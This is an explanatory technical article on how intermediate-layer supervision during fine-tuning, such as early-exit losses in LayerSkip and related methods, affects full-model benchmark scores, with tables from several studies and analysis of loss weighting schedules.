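# Capability loss from strong supervision of early transformer layers during fine-tuning, and how it is measured

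## What does it mean to supervise an early layer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, and they or others often fine-tune it afterwards by training it on a smaller body of text for a particular purpose. Both stages normally score the model only on what its last layer predicts. Some fine-tuning methods also use intermediate supervision, which adds a second score partway through the network and trains the early layers, roughly the half nearest the input, to do well on it. This can cause capability loss, a drop in the full model's scores on tasks it could do before, when it is run through all its layers as usual.

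### One token through the model

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers: stacks of similarly built layers in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, which the blogger nostalgebraist examined in *interpreting GPT* (2020), has 50,257 vocabulary entries and 48 layers. An embedding table gives each token a vector of 1,600 numbers, and this vector, the hidden state, is what passes from layer to layer. Each layer computes a correction and adds it:

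new hidden state = old hidden state + f(old hidden state)

Here f is the learned part of the layer. It consists of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms the result. After the last layer, the output head applies a final normalisation and a linear map to turn the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

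Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is high when the model confidently predicts a different one. Backpropagation then computes, from the last layer down to the first, how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. An early layer receives this signal only through the layers above it. Luo and Specia (2024) write in *Tuning Language Models by Mixture-of-Depths Ensemble* that ordinary training optimises the final representations directly and the other hidden states "only implicitly".

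Ordinary training doesn't require the hidden state at layer 5 to look like a prediction, only to be useful to layer 6. Nostalgebraist checked what such states look like by passing them through GPT-2's output head, a technique now called the logit lens. Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense, later ones produced shallow guesses such as a word of the right part of speech, and middle layers often produced a fair guess at the answer. This probably works because each layer adds to the hidden state, which puts little pressure on the network to change its coordinate system along the way. But a state can carry information that the logit lens doesn't show. In one test, the text repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", and the correct prediction appeared only in the last few layers, although the model must have kept some trace of the word until then.

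The direct reading fails on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and suggests that different layers may represent features differently. The remedy is to train a small translator for each layer that maps the layer's hidden state into the form the output head expects. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used such translators to read four models layer by layer in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of those first guesses had changed by the last layer. The researchers think this happens because the first layer has gathered very little context, so a very common word is the best guess.

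### Adding a second loss

Intermediate supervision changes what training minimises. In general form:

total loss = last-layer loss + Σ w(ℓ) × intermediate loss(ℓ)

The sum runs over the supervised layers ℓ, and w(ℓ) is the supervision weight at each layer. A loss at layer 10 of 32 sends gradients to layers 1 to 10, and to the output head if the loss passes through it. Layers 11 to 32 get no gradient from this loss, but they still train on the last-layer loss, with layer 10's changed output as their input.

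Some methods use a weighted average of the layers' losses instead of a sum, which makes the balance between layers harder to see. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) weights each layer's loss in proportion to its layer number, to favour the higher layers. In the eight-layer model used for the paper's analysis, the last layer gets 8/36 of the total weight, or 22%, while the bottom four layers together get 28%.

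The most common target for the intermediate loss is the next token. In this early-exit loss, the supervised layer's hidden state goes through an output head, and the loss is computed as it is at the last layer. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's existing output head for every layer, whereas several older methods gave each layer its own head. A softer version replaces the correct token with the last layer's whole probability distribution. Luo and Specia do this in their arithmetic experiments for the two layers just below the last, whose predictions are already nearly complete. At layer 4, the same target would be much further from what the layer ordinarily produces.

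Another target is a reference hidden state, a vector that the supervised state is trained to resemble, usually taken from a frozen copy of the original model. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) converts an ordinary language model into a diffusion model, which restores corrupted text and can use context on both sides of each position. A frozen copy of the original reads the clean text, and the loss penalises the angle between the two models' hidden states, layer by layer. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, uses a reference state to insert facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on the statement that a person is now a citizen of Japan, a model can repeat the statement and still name the old country's head of state. Shi therefore pulls the hidden state of the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person towards the one the original model has on reading "This is about Japan". The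 method is similar, but the supervised layer is a late one, layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. A second term uses reference states to prevent change, by keeping the phrase's hidden state where it was for other people.

The third target is a known intermediate step of a problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught Llama 3 8B Instruct invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse without allowing written reasoning, so the model had to identify Hay internally before it could find Showing. They supervised the output of layer 10 of 32 at the last token of the words describing the missing person. One version of the loss required the output head to predict "Hay" from that state, and the other required the state to point in the same direction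 as the embedding of "Hay". The intermediate loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed high on new ones, which shows that a layer can meet its target on the training data without learning the computation the target stood for. Accuracy on new two-step questions did not rise above chance.

### Four ways for supervision to be strong

The simplest way to strengthen supervision is to increase the weight on its loss. Luo and Specia use a weight of 0.0001, Balesni and colleagues use 0.01 for the predicted token and 0.1 for the embedding, and Shi uses 3. These weights are hard to compare because they multiply quantities of quite different sizes. In the experiments of Balesni and colleagues, a value near chance was about 10 for the token loss and about 0.2 for the similarity to the embedding. Comparing the weights requires knowing the size of each loss or, better, its gradient.

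Supervision is also stronger at earlier layers, because fewer layers have processed the input by then. Gupta and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, their models ranked the valid options highest within the first half of the network and chose between them in the second half. A loss that demands the right option at a quarter of the depth therefore requires the model to choose much earlier than it normally does.

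Methods also differ in how many layers they supervise at once. Balesni and colleagues constrained one layer at one token of each question, while an early-exit loss can cover every layer and every token. The effects of these losses accumulate in the earliest layers. With a loss at each of 32 layers, the weights of layer 1 receive gradients from all 32 losses, while those of layer 32 receive gradients from only one.

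Finally, the effect depends on how many weights can change. If all of them can, the early loss can alter layers that the full model depends on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits this change by training small added matrices and leaving the original ones fixed. Freezing the backbone and training only separate added parts prevents it. Schuster and colleagues used a frozen backbone when training the small classifier that determines when to stop, specifically to protect the main model.

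### Why anyone does it

Most of the interest in supervising early layers comes from the cost of running large models. Early exit means stopping at a layer before the last and reading the prediction there. For each token, Schuster and colleagues let the model stop as soon as a confidence score passed a threshold, which made text generation up to three times faster. With a perfect rule for when to stop, their eight-layer model needed an average of only 1.53 layers per token to summarise news articles. Those summaries scored 38.24 on a standard measure of overlap with human-written ones, against 38.32 for the full model.

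That model had been trained for early exit. Models without such training gain much less from exiting early, and most of the newer ones gain almost nothing. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured what share of its layers a model could skip on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while losing at most about 5% in accuracy. Even when the stopping rule could use the last layer's output, Llama 2 7B could skip only 4.7%, Llama 3 8B 0.2% and Qwen3-8B 0.1%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, at 7.3%. Early exit therefore requires training in most recent models, and Wei and colleagues note that such training changes the model's behaviour.

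Self-speculative decoding is meant to keep the speed of early exit without its errors. The early layers, read through the output head, draft several tokens. The remaining layers then check the whole draft in a single pass, which is much faster than generating each token with the full stack. The model keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the last layer's prediction, replaces that token with the prediction, and starts drafting again. Because both stages use the same early layers, checking can reuse the computations from drafting. Elhoushi and colleagues report speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times, depending on the task. The check guarantees that the output matches that of the full fine-tuned model, so if fine-tuning has made that model worse than the original, the output will be worse too.

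The other motive is to control what the model represents internally, as in the work of Shi and of Balesni and colleagues. They supervise the early layer's state only to improve the model's final answers.

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014) attached a classifier to every hidden layer of a network and trained all of them together with the output. Deep networks were hard to train then because gradients tended to shrink or explode as they passed back through the layers, and a local loss gave each layer its own training signal. Lee and colleagues considered whether the added losses might interfere with the network's overall performance, and reported that they did not, since error fell on all four benchmarks. Their design also limited these losses, however. Each one became zero once it fell below a threshold, and its weight could shrink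 during training. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) later warned that simple classifiers on the hidden layers can lower performance in very deep image networks. *Beyond the Final Layer*, a 2025 retrospective by Lee, Xie and colleagues, lists early exit among the method's benefits. The 2014 result is weak evidence about fine-tuning because those networks were trained from scratch and had no earlier abilities to lose.

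### Losing an ability

Any further training can make a pretrained language model lose earlier abilities, even when no loss function is applied to an intermediate layer. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces the term to work on neural networks from 1989 onwards, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that the damage can extend to reasoning, robustness and safety behaviour.

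Retention is how much of the original model's ability remains after fine-tuning, and it must be measured separately from success on the new task. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, tracks one loss for the new material and two more for what the model learned at earlier stages. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. This count can be high even when the average score stays level, if the model has learned to answer other questions. Most earlier studies, according to *CapTrack* (2026), test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in use. A lower score also does not necessarily mean that the knowledge is gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites cases in which a different prompt,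 or brief training on a few old examples, restored the performance.

Shi's experiments show why ordinary forgetting should be measured separately from the loss caused by supervision. Shi fine-tuned models on new facts by several methods and then tested them on unrelated facts that the original model had answered correctly, so the original would score 100%. On Llama-3-8B, plain fine-tuning with no intermediate loss scored 65%. LRSD, which pulls the model's middle layers towards its own late layers, scored 7%. Shi's method also supervises a hidden state, but takes its target from how the original model processes the new entity. It scored 79%, perhaps helped by the loss term that preserves facts about other people. Plain fine-tuning is the matched control, since it is the same training without the intermediate loss. Of LRSD's 93-point drop, ordinary forgetting therefore accounts for 35 points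 and the supervision for 58.

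## Does training early layers to predict the output lower the full model's scores?

The 58-point loss in Shi's comparison came from training early layers to predict an unusual target. The usual target is the next token, and the best-documented case of training with it is LayerSkip, which Elhoushi and colleagues at Meta tested on Llama models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. In most of their runs the full model scored lower, with losses ranging from unnoticeable to nine points, mainly on factual knowledge and arithmetic.

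### The LayerSkip recipe

Elhoushi and colleagues first applied Llama 1 7B's output head to the output of every layer while the model completed a short Python function. On average, the model reached its final prediction after 23.45 of its 32 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. Some tokens that look easy, such as the "for" that opens a loop, needed all 32 layers. In another case, "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, but another prediction replaced it between layers 22 and 26 before it returned. The researchers then designed a training recipe to make the model reach its final predictions in earlier layers.

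Using one output head for all layers saves memory, but the head was pretrained only on the last layer's hidden states. Fine-tuning now trains it on every layer's hidden states, so an update that improves its predictions from layer 5 also changes the full model's predictions from layer 32.

To this the recipe adds layer dropout. During training, each layer sometimes skips its own computation and passes the hidden state on unchanged:

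new hidden state = old hidden state + M × f(old hidden state)

M is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, with a fresh draw for each training example. The probability rises with depth. If the layers of an L-layer model have numbers from 0 to L − 1, it is

p(ℓ) = p_max × (2^(ℓ/(L−1)) − 1)

where p_max is the rate at the last layer. In a 32-layer model with p_max at 0.1, the first layer never drops out, a layer halfway up drops out about 4% of the time, and the last layer 10%. This discourages the model from leaving too much of the work to its later layers. A rising rate also gave a lower training loss than a constant rate with the same average.

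The early-exit loss gives later layers larger weights because prediction is easier there. The weights always add up to 1, so any weight given to the early layers reduces the weight on the last layer.

Elhoushi and colleagues found that supervising every layer at every step slowed training and lowered the accuracy of the last layer, though they give no figures for this. They tried two schedules to avoid this. The rotating schedule supervises one layer in every R and shifts to the next set of layers at each step. For Llama 2 7B they set R to 8, so four of the 32 layers had a loss at each step, and each layer had one every eighth step. For the 40-layer Llama 2 13B they set R to 39, so at most two layers had a loss at once. The gradual schedule starts with the last layer and adds one lower layer at a time until, halfway through training, every layer has a loss.

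### What the full models lost

Elhoushi and colleagues applied the recipe to released Llama models by continuing their pretraining on a broad mix of text and code. The two Llama 2 models trained on 52 billion more tokens, and Llama 3 8B on 419 billion. This probably does less damage to existing abilities than most fine-tuning, since broad data continues to train them. The Llama 3 results come from the October 2024 version of the paper.

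The table below shows the full model's percentage scores as released and after LayerSkip training. TriviaQA contains factual questions with free-form answers, GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems, and HumanEval contains short programming problems.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 46.0 | 43.1 | −2.9 |
| | TriviaQA | 58.5 | 56.8 | −1.7 |
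| | GSM8K | 14.3 | 12.2 | −2.1 |
| | HumanEval | 13.4 | 15.9 | +2.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 55.2 | 53.7 | −1.5 |
| | TriviaQA | 66.2 | 66.3 | +0.1 |
| | GSM8K | 29.3 | 27.4 | −1.9 |
| | HumanEval | 18.9 | 18.3 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 66.5 | 60.5 | −6.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 65.5 | 62.5 | −3.0 |
| | GSM8K | 54.2 | 45.0 | −9.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 31.2 | 24.8 | −6.4 |
| | TriviaQA | 36.1 | 31.3 | −4.8 |

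Elhoushi and colleagues call the drop on Llama 2 minimal. That is fair for the 13B model, whose scores rose on nine of their eighteen tests and fell on the other nine, but less so for the 7B model, whose scores fell on twelve and rose on only four. The 7B model also had heavier supervision, with twice the weight setting and more layers supervised per step, so its size may not explain its worse results.

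The Llama 3 losses are larger in points, and Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that this is because Llama 3's early layers were much worse at predicting text to begin with. But the gap narrows when each loss is measured as a share of the model's original score above guessing. On MMLU, where each question has four options and guessing scores 25%, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both lost 14% of their margin above guessing. On GSM8K, where guessing almost never works, they lost 15% and 17% of their scores. The 13B model lost only about 5% and 6% on the two benchmarks. A two-point drop on a weak model can therefore be as serious as a nine-point drop on a strong one. The comparison does not show that the two model families are equally fragile, because Llama 3 8B was much more capable to begin with and had a lower weight setting than Llama 2 7B.

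Llama 3.2 1B is the worst case. Its MMLU score fell from six points above guessing to slightly below it, so after training the full model had lost whatever ability it had shown on this test.

Small changes in these scores are weak evidence about the effect of early-layer training. The 7B model's 2.5-point gain on HumanEval is four more problems solved out of 164, and the 13B model's 0.6-point loss is one fewer. Code in the new training data could easily explain the gain. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, solved about 120 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

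The damage also varied by type of test. Nine of the eighteen are common-sense tests, in which the model picks, for example, the more likely ending to a story or the more sensible way to do a household task. The average score on those nine went from 63.4 to 63.3 for Llama 2 7B, from 65.9 to 66.1 for Llama 2 13B, from 65.9 to 65.2 for Llama 3 8B and from 55.2 to 54.3 for Llama 3.2 1B. Someone who ran only these tests would conclude that the training did almost no damage. On NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B fell from 30.3 to 27.5 and Llama 3.2 1B from 11.9 to 9.1, similar to their drops on TriviaQA.

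GSM8K scores may fall so much partly because the problems take several steps. If a solution has eight steps and each becomes 2% less likely to be right, the whole solution becomes about 15% less likely to be right. This can't be the full explanation, because scores also fell on MMLU, where each answer is a single letter.

All of these figures compare the trained model with the released one, so they include the effects of the extra data and of layer dropout. Without a matched control, they don't show how much of each change the early-exit loss caused.

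### What the middle layers gained

The recipe did improve the middle layers. The next table gives their scores when the model stops halfway and outputs its prediction from there. It also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

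| Model | Middle layer | MMLU, middle layer | TriviaQA, middle layer | Perplexity, middle layer | Perplexity, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16 of 32 | 38.9 → 40.2 | 0.6 → 11.8 | 1,900 → 8.1 | 4.32 → 4.30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 of 40 | 49.2 → 52.9 | 4.4 → 11.4 | 507 → 10.5 | 3.97 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 27.6 → 38.1 | 0.0 → 14.8 | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 of 16 | 25.8 → 25.9 | 0.0 → 2.0 | 218,000 → 22.1 | 8.52 → 8.38 |

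The perplexities show that before the training, the middle layer of Llama 3 8B was useless as a predictor when read through the output head, and that afterwards it could produce readable text. Elhoushi and colleagues show the same change with samples from Llama 2 7B stopped at layer 20 of 32. When asked to continue a line about the capital of Egypt, the original model repeated the word "Egyptian", while the trained model wrote fluent but inaccurate paragraphs about pyramids.

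The middle layers became more fluent without gaining much knowledge. Llama 3 8B's middle layer gained almost 15 points on TriviaQA, but the full model still scored more than four times as high. The best result was on MMLU, where layer 20 of the 13B model ended within a point of layer 40, though it had been only six points behind before training. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions are easier for a middle layer because the model needs to choose one token from a handful of options, whereas in an open answer it must choose each token from thousands, and one mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong.

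For Llama 3.2 1B, the training lowered the full model's MMLU score to chance level without improving layer 8's score, which was at chance both before and after.

The last column matters most for detecting such losses. On Llama 3 8B, MMLU fell by six points and GSM8K by nine, while the full model's perplexity improved from 5.63 to 5.38 on Wikipedia and from 2.56 to 2.37 on program code. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens depend on grammar and topic, so a model can predict them well without knowing any particular fact or doing arithmetic. The 419 billion extra tokens probably helped too, since they would have made the model better at ordinary text with or without early exits. Perplexity is close to the quantity that training minimises, so a developer who watched only the last layer's loss would have thought the model was improving.

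The one exception was a selection of books, on which the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B nearly doubled, from 1.23 to 2.39. A perplexity so close to 1 suggests that the model had more or less memorised the text, in which case this rise would be another sign of lost recall.

Summarisation scores showed no clear loss either. When Llama 2 7B summarised news articles, its overlap with human-written summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.079 for the original model and 0.078 for the trained one. For the 13B model, it was 0.098 in both cases. The summaries were generated with self-speculative decoding, so they reflect the full model's quality. However, the scores are low, the measure is crude, and Elhoushi and colleagues did not repeat the test on Llama 3.

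### Training on a single task

Two of the LayerSkip experiments are fine-tuning in the usual sense, and both have a matched control. In one, Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 24-layer Llama model with 1.5 billion parameters on TOPv2, a dataset for turning a person's request into a structured command. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The full model scored 85.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.9% after fine-tuning with LayerSkip, which means it made about a fifth more mistakes with LayerSkip.

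In exchange, the LayerSkip model worked well when stopped early. It scored 62.9% at layer 6, 79.4% at layer 12 and 83.3% at layer 18, whereas the ordinary model produced no correct commands with layers missing. The LayerSkip model scored slightly higher at layer 18 than at layer 24, so its last six layers had apparently stopped contributing to this task. It still did worse than a model that had learned to use all 24 layers.

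The other experiment fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on 5.2 billion tokens, mostly code, from the data mix behind Meta's Code Llama models. On two coding tests, the full model did almost as well as a copy trained on the same number of tokens without LayerSkip.

The difference in schedules may explain why one run lost three points and the other almost nothing, even though both used the highest supervision weight the recipe allows. The coding run used the rotating schedule with R at 16, so two layers had a loss at any one step. The TOPv2 run used the gradual schedule, so every layer had a loss throughout the second half of training, which Elhoushi and colleagues had found harmful. But the TOPv2 model was also much smaller, had twice the layer dropout and learned a different task, so this comparison can't establish that the schedule caused the difference.

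At least for TOPv2, the experiments show that early-exit training can lower the full model's performance on the task it is being trained for. Neither experiment measures retention, since both tested the model only on what it had just learned.

Elhoushi and colleagues also used the recipe to pretrain two models from scratch, on 26 billion tokens each. Compared with models trained on the same amount of text without it, the last layer did slightly worse on some tests and better on others. This is encouraging for building early exits in from the start, which they suggest for future models. The evidence is modest, though, because after so little training, models with and without the recipe were close to guessing on several tests, which the paper does not mention. The models with layer dropout also used a learning rate at least twice as high, so the comparison does not isolate the recipe's effect.

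### Results from other groups

The clearest claim that the full model loses nothing predates LayerSkip and comes from *Accelerating LLaMA Inference by Enabling Intermediate Layer Decoding via Instruction Tuning* (Varshney, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023). Its method, LITE, adds losses at intermediate layers during instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The paper reports that the intermediate layers learned to generate good text and the final layer generated as well as before.

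The LITE result is compatible with the LayerSkip tables because it concerns generation ability, and the quality of generated text can hold up while particular abilities decline, as the Llama 2 summaries suggest. A response can be fluent, relevant and helpful in tone even if the model's arithmetic performance has fallen by a seventh. The result is therefore good evidence that intermediate losses needn't harm a model's writing, but weaker evidence that they leave its knowledge and reasoning intact. It also comes from a generation of models whose early layers were easier to read predictions from.

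In *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in two older models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both have 12 layers and read a whole text at once, in both directions. After fine-tuning, they assign the text a label instead of continuing it. Shan and colleagues fine-tuned them on seven language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, once in the normal way and once with a loss at every layer. Each layer made its prediction through the model's final output layer, and the 12 losses were added with equal weights throughout training.

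The scores for the jointly trained models come from early exit under an "ideal" rule, which stops at the first layer whose answer agrees with the last layer's. This rule never changes an answer, so the scores are those of the full model.

On that reading, joint training lowered the full model's score on every task in both models. The largest drops were on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

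| Task | BERT, normal | BERT, joint | RoBERTa, normal | RoBERTa, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 70.0 | 62.1 | 72.6 | 67.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 82.6 | 79.0 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 56.5 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| MNLI (does one sentence support another?) | 84.9 | 83.8 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
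| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 92.9 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 94.0 |

Scores on the seventh task, on duplicate questions, fell by less than a point in both models. RTE has only 277 evaluation questions, so BERT's eight-point drop is 22 answers, and a single run gives only a rough estimate of its size. The consistency of the drops is more convincing than any one figure, because fourteen drops out of fourteen would be surprising if joint training made no difference, even though the two models share their tasks.

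Joint training's effect on speed varied a great deal. With the ideal stopping rule, it raised BERT's speedup on MNLI from 1.63 to 3.00 times and lowered its score by one point. On RTE, it raised the speedup only from 2.69 to 2.87 times and lowered the score by eight points. On MRPC, it made RoBERTa less accurate and reduced its speedup from 3.52 to 2.59 times.

Like the TOPv2 experiment, this one measures performance on the new task, not retention. Shan and colleagues raise the possibility that joint training makes large language models forget what they learned in pretraining, but the GLUE scores don't measure that. The effect is in the same direction as in LayerSkip, though a different group found it in a different kind of model. The results may also show what happens without LayerSkip's precautions, since Shan and colleagues' method supervises every layer at every step.

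Those results all date from 2024 or earlier. Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) ran the main later test in *What Layers When*, which introduces a rival method called GateSkip. GateSkip trains small gates that scale down what each layer adds to the hidden state, and it uses no training loss at intermediate layers. For comparison, they also trained Llama 3.2 1B with LayerSkip. Even with no computation saved, the LayerSkip model averaged 10.65% on two tests with written reasoning, against 30.97% for the plain Llama model, and 38.25% on a set of multiple-choice tests, against 49.12%.

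If these are full-model scores, the loss is far greater than any in Elhoushi and colleagues' own tables. They may not be full-model scores, because Laitenberger and colleagues report exactly the same LayerSkip figure at every level of savings. They may have run the model once, at one depth, and copied the result across. They also give the written reasoning score as 13.1 in their text, not 10.65, and they list no settings for LayerSkip, so the supervision weight and schedule are unknown.

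Scores on individual tests offer some evidence that the later paper's LayerSkip model ran at or near full depth rather than stopping halfway, although prompts and scoring may differ between the two papers. On PIQA, a common-sense test, that model scored 72.3%, while Elhoushi and colleagues' version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 72.9% at full depth and 62.8% at its middle layer. On HellaSwag, which involves choosing the right ending, the later model scored 42.4%, compared with 45.5% for Elhoushi and colleagues' version at full depth and 31.7% at its middle layer.

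After LayerSkip training, Llama 3.2 1B's common-sense scores held up fairly well, but it did no better than guessing on harder multiple-choice questions. It scored 21.3% on the science and maths part of MMLU and 19.0% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. Elhoushi and colleagues also found that the same model did no better than guessing on MMLU after LayerSkip training.

The collapse in written reasoning is harder to interpret. For those tests, Laitenberger and colleagues trained for about 15,500 steps on one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens per step. That is at most about 63 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Llama 2 received. A run that short may disturb the early layers without giving the later ones time to adapt. Schuster and colleagues' early-exit training did even worse in the same comparison, at about 3% on written reasoning, although its scores are also identical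 at every level of savings. The safest conclusion is that early-exit training can severely lower a small model's scores when there is little training data, and that the 20-point gap should not be read as LayerSkip's normal effect.

GateSkip also scored below the plain model even when it saved no computation, with 23.53% on written reasoning and 47.35% on the multiple-choice tests. Some of the loss may therefore come from adapting a small pretrained model to variable depth, whatever the method.

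More recent models could be harder to train this way. Wei and colleagues compared each layer's output with the last layer's and found that in Llama 2 7B, the outputs approached the final one early and smoothly. In Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models, they remained far from it until the last few layers. In Qwen2-7B, the middle layers' scores over the vocabulary had almost no correlation with the final scores, or even a negative one. An early-exit loss would have to change such layers a lot.

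However, some newer models suit early exit about as well as older ones or better. Wei and colleagues also rate each model's suitability from 0 to 1, combining how similar each layer's output is to the final one with how many layers stopping there would save. Llama 2 7B gets 0.52, Llama 3 8B 0.46 and Qwen2-7B 0.36, but Qwen3-8B gets 0.51 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.59. If the training lowers the full model's scores because early outputs are far from the final one, GPT-OSS-20B should lose less than Llama 3 8B did. But the ratings don't measure that loss, which only a training run with benchmarks before and after it could show.

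## Does stronger supervision cost more?

Elhoushi and colleagues used the same supervision weight for TOPv2 and code, but only the TOPv2 model clearly lost accuracy. Increasing supervision does eventually reduce the full model's capability, but the weight is a poor guide to how much of the training goes to the early layers. At low weights, the reduction is also too small for most tests to detect.

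### What a weight setting means in practice

LayerSkip sets the strength of early supervision with a single scale, s, between 0 and 1. With the layers again numbered from 0 to L − 1, each layer before the last gets a raw weight of

e(ℓ) = s × (0 + 1 + … + ℓ) = s × ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2

and the last layer gets

e(L − 1) = (L − 1) + s × (L − 2)(L − 1)/2

At each training step, the recipe adds up the raw weights of the layers whose loss is switched on and divides each weight by that total, so the shares sum to 1.

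In a model with 32 layers and a scale of 0.2, the last layer's raw weight is 31 + 0.2 × 465 = 124, and the raw weights of the other 31 layers add up to 992. If every layer has a loss at the same step, the last layer gets 124/1,116 of the total weight, or 11%. The first 16 layers together get 12%, and the 15 layers in between get 77%. If the only added loss is at the sixteenth layer (number 15), whose raw weight is 24, the last layer gets 124/148, or 84%.

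The next table gives the last layer's share at other scales.

| Scale | Loss at every layer | Loss at the sixteenth and last layers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 81% |

Raising the scale above 0.1 hardly changes anything, because the last layer's raw weight also contains the scale and grows along with the others. The schedule matters far more. If heavier supervision explains why Llama 2 7B lost more capability than the 13B model, the number of layers supervised per step is a likelier reason than the doubled scale.

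These shares assume that the last layer's loss is on at every step, but the formula's rotating schedule, read literally, turns it off on most steps, as it does for the other layers. With R at 8 and a scale of 0.2, the last layer of a 32-layer model would then get 59% of the loss on one step in eight and none on the rest, an average of 7%. If its loss is always on, the average is about 51%. The results fit an always-on loss better. On the literal reading, the last layer of Llama 2 13B would have had a loss on only one step in 39, yet that model lost less capability than the other Llama models trained the same way. Anyone reproducing the recipe should first check which version the code uses.

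*BITSKIP* (Bhuvaneswaran and Liu, 2025) uses an early-exit loss that favours earlier layers, whereas LayerSkip favours later ones. In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, it weights each layer's loss by 1/(ℓ + 1), which gives the first layer 32% of the early-exit loss and the last layer less than 3%. It then multiplies the whole early-exit loss by 0.3 and adds it to an ordinary last-layer loss at full weight. The last layer therefore keeps about 78% of the total prediction loss, seven times its share in LayerSkip when every layer is supervised.

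Perplexity still rose by 10%, from 228.8 to 252.4, and by 17% in a version of the model that rounds its numbers differently. It's hard to attribute these increases to the weighting, because the early-exit runs also used heavy layer dropout and the supervised layers hardly learned to predict at all. In the version with the 17% rise, each of the first six layers had a perplexity above 50,257, the size of the vocabulary, which is worse than guessing every token with equal probability. A layer that had learned only which words are common would do far better, so the early-exit loss may not have worked as intended.

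In *GREEN-CODE*, Ilager, Briem and Brandic (2025) fine-tuned the pretrained models Llama 3.2 3B and OPT 2.7B to complete code. They gave 70% of the total weight to exits in the first half of the network, 20% to later exits and 10% to the last layer. They expect extra weight on lower layers to reduce overall performance, but they tried only weightings that favour the earliest exits. Their main comparison is with models that were not fine-tuned on the code, so gains from the new data could hide a loss of capability caused by the weighting.

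### Changing the weight and nothing else

Bae, Fisch and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test in *Relaxed Recursive Transformers*. They halved the size of an 18-layer Gemma model by keeping nine layers and running them twice. After 15 billion tokens of training, the converted model averaged 51.7% on seven tasks, against 60.1% for the unconverted Gemma after the same amount of training. They then trained the converted model on 15 billion more tokens with an early-exit loss at the end of the first loop, halfway through the computation, and repeated this with different weights on that loss. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of such models, that the weight of the final exit stayed at 1.

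| Weight of the first exit | First-exit accuracy | Final accuracy | Final perplexity on books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% | 15.23 |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% | 15.31 |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% | 15.75 |

The first exit gained 6.4 points over this range, while final accuracy changed by at most 0.4. Le and colleagues suggest that early supervision can help both exits, since both improved as supervision strength rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The evidence for the final exit is weak because a few answers can shift the average. OpenBookQA, one of the seven tasks, has 500 questions, and seven more correct answers on it would raise the average by 0.2 points.

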